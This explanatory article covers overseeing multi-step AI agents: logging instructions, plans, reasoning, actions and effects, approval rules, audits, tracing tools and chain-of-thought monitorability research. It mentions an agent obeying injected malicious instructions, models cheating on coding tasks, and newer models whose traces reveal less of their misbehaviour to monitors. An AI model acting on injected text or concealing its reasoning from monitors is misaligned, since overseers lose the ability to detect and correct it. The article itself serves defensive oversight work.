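# Layered observability for multi-step AI agents: logging reasoning, setting escalation boundaries and auditing both

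## AI agents, their runs and the three parts of oversight

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task is finished. Agents write software, search the web, handle customers' requests and maintain databases, often for hours without anyone checking each action. Layered observability is a way of overseeing this work, and it has three parts. The people responsible for an agent record what it does at every level, from the instruction it received to the effect it had. They decide in advance which events must wait for a decision, and they periodically test their oversight by trying to defeat it.

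### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It can act because the program around it, called the harness, gives it tools, which are functions that run a shell command, query a database or send an email. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent for the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on what the agent may do and where it is working, and the user's request. The model then returns either a request for a tool call or a closing message. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

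One pass through the loop is a step. A call to a tool is an action, and everything from the instruction to the finish is a run. (The companies' own word is "turn", which is confusing, because OpenAI uses it for the whole journey from request to reply and Anthropic uses it for a single step.)

Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its agent toolkit. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first step, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it calls no tool and writes one sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug. The run has four steps and five actions. A larger job can chain dozens of actions, and Bolin considers hundreds possible.

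Many models also write text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they act or answer. In Codex, this trace arrives as a separate item ahead of the tool call, and the harness feeds it back into the next prompt together with the tool's output. The prompt therefore keeps growing, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, so an agent late in a long run may be working from a summary of what its user asked for. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way.

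For longer tasks, the agent needs a plan. Codex has a built-in tool that the model uses to write and revise its plan. Other systems divide the work among several agents. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build harnesses, describes designs in which one agent breaks the goal into parts and others carry them out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a piece of research and then creates subagents to search in parallel. A subagent runs its own loop with its own context, and in Anthropic's toolkit it returns only its final response. This saves space in the main agent's context, but it also means that the main agent never sees how the subagent did its work.

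An agent's closing message deserves some suspicion. As Bolin points out, the main output of a software agent is often the code it has written or changed on the machine. A message such as "I added the file you asked for" marks the end of the run but doesn't establish that the file is correct.

### A run at an online shop

The example from here on is a fictional online shop that uses an agent to maintain its databases. An engineer tells the agent to "clear out stale test customers". The agent plans four stages: find the customer accounts that staff created for testing and no longer use, export a copy of them, delete their rows, and check the result. It delegates the export to a subagent, which copies the rows and replies that the export is complete.

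The agent then writes a command to delete rows from the table it has picked, whose name suggests testing. But production, the live system that serves the shop's paying customers, uses the same table and needs those rows. An approval rule holds the command just before it reaches the database.

The shop has 1,000 runs a day of 40 actions each, and 1 action in 10,000 would do harm if it went ahead.

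### The five levels of a run

An agent works at five levels, and the shop's run has something to inspect at each of them.

| Level | What it is | In the shop's run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the person asked for | "Clear out stale test customers", with no definition of "stale" or "test" |
| Plan | The stages into which the agent splits the task | Find, export, delete, check |
| Reasoning | The text the model writes before it acts | The agent takes the table's name as proof that the table holds only test data |
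| Action | A call to a tool | The command to delete rows from that table |
| Effect | What changes in the world | Rows that the live shop needs would disappear |

Suppose the deletion had gone through and the shop's engineers could see only the last level, the effect. They would know that rows were missing but not why, because different faults can produce the same result. The instruction may have been too vague. The plan may have lacked a stage for finding out who else uses the table. Or the plan may have been sound, and the agent put the wrong table name into a single command. The first fault calls for a clearer instruction, the second for an extra stage in the plan, and the third for a tighter limit on what the delete tool will accept.

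Reviewing actions one by one is not enough either. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, gives the example of an agent working as a secretary that sorts a message, drafts a reply and declines a meeting. Each action can be defensible on its own, so a reviewer who judged them separately would approve them all, even if the series as a whole moved away from what the person would endorse.

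### Where "observability" comes from

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked how much an operator can learn about the inside of a system from its instruments. A system's state is the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict its later behaviour. Inputs are what an operator can change, such as a car's accelerator and steering wheel, and outputs are what an operator can measure, such as its speed. A system is completely observable if measurements of its outputs over a finite time are enough to determine its state exactly. Otherwise, some aspect of its behaviour "cannot be inferred from the measurements".

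Kalman gave an exact test of observability for simple systems. In these systems, the state is a list x of n numbers that changes at each step by a fixed rule, x(k+1) = Φx(k), where Φ is an invertible matrix. A single instrument reads one weighted sum of those numbers, y(k) = b·x(k), so each reading gives one equation about the state. The system is completely observable exactly when n successive readings give n independent equations.

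Two leaking tanks that share one gauge illustrate this. The gauge shows only their total volume. If both tanks lose the same fraction of their water every hour, no number of readings will show how the water is divided between them, and only a second gauge will help. If they lose different known fractions, two readings are enough to work out the division.

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) shows that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer it. Two systems can therefore respond identically to every test and still differ internally. These theorems hold for linear systems, and a language model is not linear, so the term "observability" applies to agents only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because it suggests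 that collecting more data from the same level of a run may not reveal what that level leaves hidden.

Software engineers have borrowed the word in a looser sense. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open-source project that supplies tools for collecting such data, defines observability as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it, including questions that nobody foresaw. Engineers rely on a few kinds of data to do this. A log is a message with a time attached. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace follows one request through all the parts of a system, and it consists of spans, each of which covers one timed operation and links to the operation that caused it. When a customer opens a page in a web shop, the request may pass through a gateway, a service behind it and a database. Each leaves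 a span, and together the spans form the trace. (A trace in this sense has nothing to do with a model's reasoning trace.)

OpenTelemetry cautions that a shop's website may be running 100% of the time and still be unreliable if customers who click on black shoes do not always get black shoes in their cart.

### When every log line looks healthy

That gap widens with agents. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, gives two examples. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code, so software that scans logs for anomalies may flag nothing. In the second, an agent that handles expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays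 for it. The trace shows the usual path from receipt to payment, and every span completes normally.

A reviewer can find the scheduling mistake by comparing the order of the actions with the instruction. Finding the expenses mistake takes more than that, because the agent acted in the correct order but misclassified the tour.

The same survey reports an experiment on how much a check of the final result misses. The researchers built 32 small tasks, such as updating a customer's order, ran each three times, and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 samples, such as the agent picking the wrong order or skipping a policy check. Every update to an order left a permanent entry, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it later but could not erase the change from the record. With no intervention, 25% of samples ended with the right result and 50% avoided unsafe operations. When a failed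 final check triggered a repair, correct results rose to 99%, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50%. When a monitor, a program that reads a run and flags problems, checked the whole run and interrupted it at the first clear anomaly, that share rose to 87.5% and 97.9% of results were correct.

This is good evidence that a final check comes too late for irreversible harm, but weaker evidence for anything else. The monitor found all 72 planted faults and interrupted none of the 24 clean samples, a perfect score that no one should expect with faults that arise on their own. Pointing the agent to the exact step of the first error rescued only two more samples, which could be chance. The model's thinking mode was off, and the monitor read only messages, tool calls, results, errors and snapshots of the system, so the experiment leaves open whether a reasoning trace would have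 helped. Even the closely watched runs failed when a harmful action became irreversible before the next check.

### A claim to be tested, and its three parts

The central claim of layered observability is that oversight should go as deep as the agent's planning. If an agent plans in stages, delegates and reasons before it acts, its overseers should be able to inspect each of those levels and stop the run at any of them. The scheduling and expenses cases make this plausible.

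A serious objection is that five levels of material could easily leave a supervisor understanding less than one level did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what a supervisor has to follow: reasoning traces, tools and their arguments, plans, exchanges between modules, and outputs. The supervisor is usually also trying to get their own work done with the agent. The paper also cites early evidence that people who work with coding agents mostly judge by quick intuition.

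So the claim needs measurements. It would fail if monitors that read plans and reasoning caught no more harm than monitors that read only actions, or if reviewers, the people who decide the cases an agent may not decide alone, judged worse with a full record than with a short one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for measurements of how much overseers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is and how well the system recovers. The presence of an approval button is not evidence of any of these.

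Oversight has three parts. The record, which is the stored log of a run at all five levels, comes first because the other two depend on it. Zhou and colleagues observe that nobody can debug, audit or improve an agent that leaves no inspectable traces.

The next part of oversight is the escalation boundary, the rule that determines which events an agent may not proceed past without a decision from someone or something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so their decisions belong at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. When an agent delegates, the operator of the coordinating layer should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. At the shop, that would include the subagent with the export. Timing matters as much as the choice of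 events. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Where the threshold should lie is an open question, especially for people who supervise many agents at once.

The remaining part is the adversarial audit, a planned test in which auditors try to make the record, the monitors or the reviewers fail. It is easy to leave out because broken oversight can look the same as a period without problems. The Singapore Consensus would let operators relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, which is sensible only if the evidence of reliability is sound. At the shop, a month without a held command could mean that the agent attempted nothing harmful or that the rule had stopped working. The shop's auditors can check with a seeded test, in which they place a known problem in the system and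 see whether anything catches it.

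## Choosing what to record at each level of a run

When the approval rule holds the shop's delete command, an engineer has to work out who asked for the deletion, why the agent picked that table, and whether the exported copy is complete. The engineer can do this only if the shop chose beforehand to store the right details, since many of them disappear when the run ends.

Two published designs cover most of what is worth storing. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes the Agent Execution Record, a fixed format for recording what an agent did and why. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a package that adds logging to agents written in Python. The list below combines their fields with a few that the shop's case needs.

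| Level | What to record |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The exact request, who made it and when; the standing instructions, the tools and the model version; what the agent may do and who granted that permission |
| Plan | Every version of the plan, the reason for each change and the step that prompted it |
| Reasoning | The reasoning trace as the model wrote it; a short note of each step's purpose and conclusion |
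| Action | The tool, its full arguments, and its result or error; start and end times; the permission that applied and any approval or refusal |
| Effect | What changed in the outside system, according to that system |
| Hand-over to a subagent | The task as the main agent worded it, the permissions passed on, the subagent's whole run and its reply |

### The instruction and the authority behind it

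The record should hold the request in the person's own words, because a tidied version such as "delete test accounts" would hide how vague the shop's request was. If the harness later replaces old messages with a summary, the record should also include the summary, because the agent works from it from then on.

It is easier to forget to record an agent's authority. Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud infrastructure, illustrate their format with an agent that diagnoses database faults. When a ticket reports that clients cannot connect to a payments database, the agent starts its record with an "envelope", which it writes once. The envelope holds the ticket, the versions of the agent, model and prompt, and a chain of authority that runs from an automatic trigger through the payments team to the agent. It also holds the agent's permission, which covers only reading the team's monitoring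 data. If the agent later restarted a database, an auditor could see from the envelope that nobody had authorised this.

The envelope also lists the three background passages that a search had placed in the agent's context. Vispute and Kadam's principle is to record what the agent received, which may be much less than what it could have looked up. At the shop, the database's documentation might mention that the live site uses the table. If the agent never received that page, it needs a better search, but a better search won't help if it received the page and wrote the delete command anyway.

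### The plan and each revision

An agent may change its plan several times in a run, so recording only the latest version is not enough. In the payments case, the first plan has four checks: the network's address book, the programs that accept database connections, the network itself and any recent changes. Step 2 shows that one of the programs accepting database connections is down, so the agent writes a second plan that focuses on the affected machine. The record stores this plan as version 2, with version 1 as the plan it replaces and step 2 as the trigger.

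An engineer who reads the shop's plan can see that it has no stage for finding out who else uses the table. If the first version had included that stage and a later one had dropped it, the engineer would need a version history to see the change and a pointer to the step that triggered it to help explain it.

### The reasoning behind each step

The simplest approach is to keep the model's reasoning trace word for word and attach it to its step. Vispute and Kadam want more. In their format, the agent fills in three fields at every step:

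- **Intent** is why the agent chose the action. In the payments case, it first checks the address book to rule out a network fault.
- **Observation** is what the agent concluded from the result. All the addresses work.
- **Inference** is how that conclusion changes what comes next. The agent drops the network theory and turns to the programs that accept connections.

At the end, the agent writes a verdict and lists the steps that support it, called an evidence chain. The agent concludes that one machine ran out of memory and cites steps 2, 3 and 4. It also lists the explanations it rejected and the step that ruled each one out. A reviewer can go straight to the evidence without rereading the run.

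Vispute and Kadam argue that these fields cannot in general be rebuilt afterwards from the saved state in a form that allows comparison between runs. They define the saved state at step k as S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k), where M_k is the messages so far, C_k the framework's own variables and T_k the tool calls with their arguments and results. The reasoning behind the step is R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k): the intent, the observation, the inference and the version of the plan in force. For example, two runs might make the same check at the second step, with identical tool calls but different intents. In one, the agent is working down a list, while in the other it has spotted a clue in an error message.

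This argument is stronger for comparing many runs than for investigating one. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the saved material includes the full text of every model response, so if the model wrote its reason down, a patient reader can find it. But it is hard to count how often an agent changes its plan after the first step across 1,000 runs when the wording differs every time. The shop should therefore keep the raw trace for investigating single runs and add structured fields if it plans to compare many.

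The agent has to write the structured fields itself, so their quality depends on how well its prompt specifies them. The fields also contain the agent's own explanation of its choice, which may not match what drove that choice. Vispute and Kadam describe how they plan to evaluate the format but have not published the results, and they give no figure for how much it slows an agent down.

### Actions and their effects

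The arguments are the most important part of an action to record. A log line that reads "ran a database command, success" doesn't show which table the command named. AgentTrace keeps only a summary of the arguments when it logs a call to one of the agent's own functions. That may be enough for debugging, but a summary of a delete command could easily omit the condition that limits it to certain rows. The shop should store the full arguments for any tool that can destroy something.

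The log should record the permission next to the action as well as in the envelope. The envelope shows what the agent could do in general, while the action's entry shows which rule applied and the result. The held deletion needs an entry even though it never ran, because otherwise an engineer couldn't tell whether the rule stopped the command or the agent never wrote it.

The record of an action's effect should come from the system that changed, because a success code only shows that the tool accepted the request. A database can return the number of rows a command altered, and its log can show who else was using the table. The shop can link the agent's log to the database's by sending the action's identifier with the command, so that the database stores it too.

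### Hand-overs between agents

If the subagent's export had stopped halfway but the subagent had still reported it complete, the shop's main agent might have gone ahead with the deletion, with no usable copy to restore from. The record therefore needs to include the subagent's own actions, the task as the main agent worded it, and the permissions the main agent passed on.

The record must also show which subagent belongs to which run. If each of the shop's 1,000 daily runs lasts seven minutes, about five are in progress at once on average (1,000 × 7 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 4.9). Two of them could export rows at the same time, and timestamps alone would not show which export belonged to which agent. To prevent this, the main agent usually passes an identifier with the task, and every span in the subagent's run then carries that identifier.

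Vispute and Kadam's format covers a single agent. They describe a higher-level record that would join several agents' records as future work.

### What existing systems leave out

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies of how to produce, organise and analyse agents' logs. It compares existing logging systems on ten criteria. Three concern where a system logs: across a whole run, at each call to a model or tool, and in exchanges between agents or components. Five concern what it logs: the identities and states of the agents involved, inputs and results, quantities such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. Two concern how it gets the data: through code inside the agent's framework or by interception at a boundary.

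A log of prompts and responses counts as a log of reasoning only if it explicitly includes something like a plan or a rationale. To count as permission information, a log entry has to show the permission that decided whether the action could go ahead, not just the agent's name.

Most systems record individual calls, inputs, results and timings. Wang and colleagues find that reasoning, permissions and the links between agents are recorded much less consistently. They attribute the gaps in reasoning and permissions to convenience, since software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission. To capture the links, a log must preserve who took part and how they were related, as well as what happened at each end.

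Later analysis cannot fully fill these gaps. The survey describes a system, Watson, that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be useful, but it should be labeled as a guess by another program.

Only 16 of the 90 studies appear in the comparison of logging systems, and Wang and colleagues excluded industrial documentation. The survey is therefore good evidence about research prototypes but little evidence about the commercial products a shop might buy. It is still a sensible checklist for a buyer, who could ask a vendor to show where the product stores reasoning, permissions and hand-overs.

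### Capturing a run from inside the framework

The framework that runs an agent is the natural place to record what the agent does. The instruction, the plan and the model's replies all pass through the framework, so it can attach each action to the right step as the action happens.

AgentTrace works this way. It wraps the agent's functions in extra code that logs the start and end of each call, and it sorts what it captures into three "surfaces":

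- The **operational** surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, with durations and results.
- The **cognitive** surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies, reasoning, plans and any stated confidence.
- The **contextual** surface covers dealings with outside systems, such as web addresses, database queries and the number of rows a query returned.

Every entry has the same identifying fields, including the time, the surface, and the IDs of its span and trace. An engineer can therefore follow a line of reasoning to the function it led to, and then to the database query.

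AgentTrace can store reasoning only if the model returns it in a form the package recognises, such as a marked section of the reply. Otherwise, it passes the reply on and logs no reasoning. It also lets the agent continue if logging fails, which can leave a gap in the record. AlSayyad and colleagues call the overhead minimal but report no measurement of it.

A bigger drawback is that logging depends on the framework. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers adding logging to a framework have to find suitable places to attach it, translate the framework's operations into standard ones, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. This takes substantial time for each framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan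 and the finished code.

Vendors are also taking on some of the recording. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces from its platform to the tools developers already use. This is especially useful for agents that run on a vendor's own servers, where customers cannot install much.

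Logging code inside the framework can still miss what an agent's scripts do. The framework records the command that starts a script, but the script may then open files and contact other machines without going through the framework again.

### Capturing a run from outside

An agent must cross some boundary to affect anything. Its tool calls may pass through a gateway, and its programs must use the operating system to open a file or a network connection. The shop's approval rule sits at such a boundary, just before the database, so it can log every command that arrives.

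*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records agents' activity at the operating-system level. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the messages between the agent and its model where the encryption software handles them as plain text. Another records what happens on the machine, such as programs starting, files opening and connections forming.

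AgentSight then uses three clues to link events to the model replies that led to them. The first is ancestry. AgentSight records which program started which, so it can trace a script back to the agent that started it. The second is time, because an event that follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds probably belongs to it. The third is content. If a reply mentions a file name and a program then opens that file, the two probably go together. A second model checks the combined trace for suspicious activity.

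In one test, an agent followed malicious instructions it encountered while working. AgentSight captured the whole sequence as 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the sequence because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. In another test, AgentSight followed six coding agents and found that they repeatedly waited for one another to release files. These are single demonstrations. An auditor would most want to know how often the matching connects an event to the wrong reply, but Zheng and colleagues do not report this.

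They measured the overhead using Claude Code on three software tasks, with three runs each way. Exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling a repository 0.4%, for an average of 2.9%. At that rate, a seven-minute run at the shop would take about 12 seconds longer. With so few runs, the exact percentages are unreliable. The 4.9% is a difference of about one second, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

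Newer systems address the matching problem. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSight loses the connection when an action is delayed or runs outside the agent's family of programs. The AgentLoupe tool labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the files and connections involved, so that it follows the work. Its reported average overhead is below 8%. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks programs and files in a similar way, including short-lived programs that outlast the framework's own trace, and reports an overhead of 0.2–3.5%. The three teams used different tasks and machines, so their figures do not show which tool is fastest, but they do suggest that slowdown is seldom a good reason to go without this kind of capture.

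Boundary capture is also becoming available in off-the-shelf tools. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool, which records the activity of Linux applications without changing their source code.

A probe on the agent's machine would record the command sent to the shop's database but not which rows changed, because the database runs elsewhere. The shop needs the database's log to identify those rows.

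### Comparing the two accounts

Wang and colleagues find that most systems capture data inside the framework, fewer capture it at a boundary, and very few do both. Yet using both sources allows a check that neither allows alone.

Vispute and Kadam's design keeps three independent logs alongside the agent's own account: messages to and from the agent's tools, shell commands, and changes to files. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the run, a separate program checks that every logged call has a matching step in the agent's account, that every step has a matching call, and that the tools and inputs agree. It then gives the run a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

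For example, an agent might report searching a data centre region in Montreal when its request named Ashburn. Neither a person reading the agent's account nor a probe checking the request would find anything wrong, so detecting the mistake requires comparing the two. The comparison can establish what the agent did, but not whether its reasons were genuine.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

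A team that buys a logging product will probably encounter OpenTelemetry's conventions, a set of agreed names for spans and their fields. These shared names let one tool read another's records. Greptime (2026) points out that tracing already had standard spans for web requests and database queries, but none for calling an agent.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* fills that gap. An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's work and contains a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each action. If the agent calls a subagent, the first span also contains another `invoke_agent` span, which holds the subagent's own calls. A later version adds `invoke_workflow` for a larger process and separates agents that run on a remote service from those that run in the same program as their caller.

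The conventions always require an agent's span to record the operation and the model's provider. They also require the agent's name, its version and the conversation's identifier when these are available. They recommend recording token counts, which measure how much text the model read and wrote. The messages to and from the model, its standing instructions and the definitions of its tools are "opt-in", so a logging tool leaves them out unless someone asks for them.

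Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, adds that the arguments of tool calls are opt-in too, and that the setting that controls all this is off by default. A team that installs a standard product with its default settings would therefore get a diagram of every run with timings and token counts but no reasoning or commands, and could mistake it for a full record.

There are good reasons for this default. Holloran, a software developer, notes that prompts often contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of logging systems, and that a logging vendor may control access less tightly than the shop does for its own database. The default suits performance monitoring, but not oversight of an agent that can delete customer records. The shop has to turn on content capture for the agents that warrant it, then protect what it stores. Even then, the log can include only the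 reasoning that the model's provider returns.

The conventions are also unfinished. TrueFoundry, an AI software vendor, reports that version 1.42.0 moved them from OpenTelemetry's main collection to their own repository. According to Holloran, everything in that repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December 2026, so field names may change. He advises developers to pin the version of the logging software they use.

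Before then, some parts of the shop's system might use old names while others use new ones, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging tools that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier not to switch to newer names by default. A monitor that searches for only one set of names would miss the actions logged under the other.

Even fields with the same name can measure different things. OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from an earlier call, whereas Anthropic's excludes it. The conventions call for the total, but a poorly written tool may copy the provider's number. A rule that flags unusually large runs would then treat the same job differently depending on which provider's model ran it.

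### The near-deletion as a span tree

The tree below shows how the shop might record its held command. It leaves out most of the steps. The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, and the other labels are in plain words.

```
invoke_agent  database-maintenance          14:00:20, still open
|  instruction   "clear out stale test customers"
|  requested by  engineer, data team
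|  permission    read and write customer tables; granted by data team
|  plan 1        find, export, delete, check
|
|- step 1
|  |- chat          reasoning: "Look for tables with test accounts."
|  |- execute_tool  list_tables
|       result      customers, customers_test, orders
|
|- step 2
|  |- chat          reasoning: "Copy customers_test before deleting."
|  |- invoke_agent  export-helper
|     |  task         "copy every row of customers_test to a file"
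|     |  permission   read customers_test; write one file
|     |- execute_tool  run_sql
|     |    arguments   SELECT * FROM customers_test
|     |    result      1,840 rows read; 1,840 rows in file
|     |  reply        "Export complete."
|
|- step 3
   |- chat          reasoning: "The name includes 'test', so every
   |                row must be test data."
   |- execute_tool  run_sql                 14:07:31, held
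        arguments   DELETE FROM customers_test
        rule        deletions need approval
        effect      0 rows changed (database log)
        other use   live shop read this table at 14:07:12 (database log)
```

An engineer can now find the answers quickly.

| Question | Field | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for this? | Requested by | An engineer on the data team |
| Did the agent have access to the table? | Permission, on the first span | Yes, to read and write |
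| Did it plan to check who else used the table? | Plan 1 | No |
| Why did it choose this table? | Reasoning, step 3 | Because of the name |
| What would it have deleted? | Arguments, step 3 | Every row |
| Is there a complete copy? | Result of the export | Yes, the file has all 1,840 rows |
| Why did the command not run? | Rule | Deletions need approval |
| Did anything change? | Effect | No |
| Does anyone need these rows? | Other use | Yes, the live shop read the table 19 seconds earlier |

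The mistake is obvious when the engineer compares the reasoning in step 3 with the last line of the tree. The reasoning comes from the framework and the evidence of live use from the database, so a team that captured only one of them would have missed the contradiction.

With OpenTelemetry's default settings and no additions, the engineer would learn that the agent had been running for seven minutes, had called one subagent and had used the tool `run_sql` twice. The instruction, the reasoning and both database commands would be missing.

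## How far logged reasoning can be trusted

According to the log, the agent chose the table at step 3 of the shop's run because its name includes "test", which the agent took to mean that every row was test data. The engineer needs to know where that explanation came from before relying on it, because logs use the label "reasoning" for at least four kinds of text, and some are much better evidence than others.

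### Four kinds of text under one label

| Kind of text | Where it comes from | What the shop's log might show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model writes it before it acts | "The name includes 'test', so every row must be test data." |
| Provider's summary | Another model condenses the trace before the customer receives it | "Identified the test table and prepared the deletion." |
| Later explanation | The model answers a question about its choice | "I chose this table because it holds the test accounts." |
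| Reconstruction | Another program infers it from inputs and outputs | "The agent probably confirmed the table's purpose in step 1." |

Only the raw trace was in the model's context when it wrote the delete command, so only the trace could have influenced the command. The summary is accurate, but it omits the step the engineer most needs to see, where the model guessed the table's contents from its name.

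OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes that unrestricted reasoning may be unfit to show to users and suggests that a separate model could summarise or sanitise it. A summary made to be fit for users may well drop the evidence that an overseer wants.

Explanations that a model gives later are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The reasoning the models wrote before replying gave monitors more information than the replies alone. The structured fields that Vispute and Kadam propose have a similar weakness.

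A reconstruction such as Watson's, which Wang and colleagues describe, is still only another program's guess.

Customers cannot always get the raw trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, lists what the main providers offered in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returned nothing by default for its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of reasoning tokens, but not the raw trace. Google displayed the thinking process beside the response in its Agent Studio console. These settings may have changed since, so the shop should check its provider's current documentation and label each piece of logged reasoning by kind, such as full text or summary. If the provider withholds raw text that the shop needs, the shop can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

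### Faithfulness and monitorability

A raw trace can still mislead. Researchers ask whether it is faithful, meaning it accurately describes the internal reasoning that produced the model's output, and whether it is monitorable, meaning a monitor can use it to predict what the model does.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor. If the shop's agent chose the table by its name but wrote that it had read the documentation, the trace would misstate the agent's reasoning, but a monitor could learn from it that the agent was about to delete every row. A trace can also be faithful but useless to a monitor that cannot follow it.

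Faithfulness is hard to test because a tester would have to know what happened inside the model. To test monitorability, a tester only needs to know what the model did. OpenAI's 2025 study does this with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, using three designs:

- In an **intervention** test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a science question. The monitor has to detect from the trace that the hint influenced the answer.
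- In a **process** test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an **outcome** test, researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study, scores each monitor by multiplying two rates:

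score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and correctly passes 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score treats the two rates the same, so a monitor that catches 90% and passes 80% also scores 0.72. At the shop, which has 40,000 actions a day, the monitor that passes 90% of harmless actions would wrongly flag about 4,000 a day, and the one that passes 80% would wrongly flag about 8,000.

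The labels can also be wrong. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open ...*, a post on the research forum LessWrong, points out that researchers often use rules of thumb to decide whether a model did the behavior in question. It adds that a low score may result from a poor monitor as much as from a poor trace.

### What OpenAI found in 2025

In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. More capable monitors also did better, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped it more when it could read the model's reasoning.

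The big exception was Scruples, a test in which suggestions in the prompt push the model towards a wrong moral judgement. Monitorability was very low on this test. A model may need little or no written reasoning to give in to a suggestion, so the trace may not show that it did.

OpenAI also examined two large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI says much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

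To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They found that a smaller model that reasons at length can come close to the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing when it runs and is slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

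### Why newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that models were poor at controlling what their reasoning traces contained, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there. For a few months, this made the outlook for trusting logged reasoning seem good.

GPT-6 Astra scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical LessWrong post, quotes the model's system card (the safety report released with it), which describes the drop as a decrease in how much "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" the trace contains. The post predicts that within a year, reasoning monitors will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives them.

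In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) track two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves with better pretraining, which developers measure by perplexity. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and can do more without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen the second.

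If that is right, a major way of making models more capable also makes them harder to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that neither ability perfectly predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares control over reasoning with monitorability in 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the kind of control and the test.

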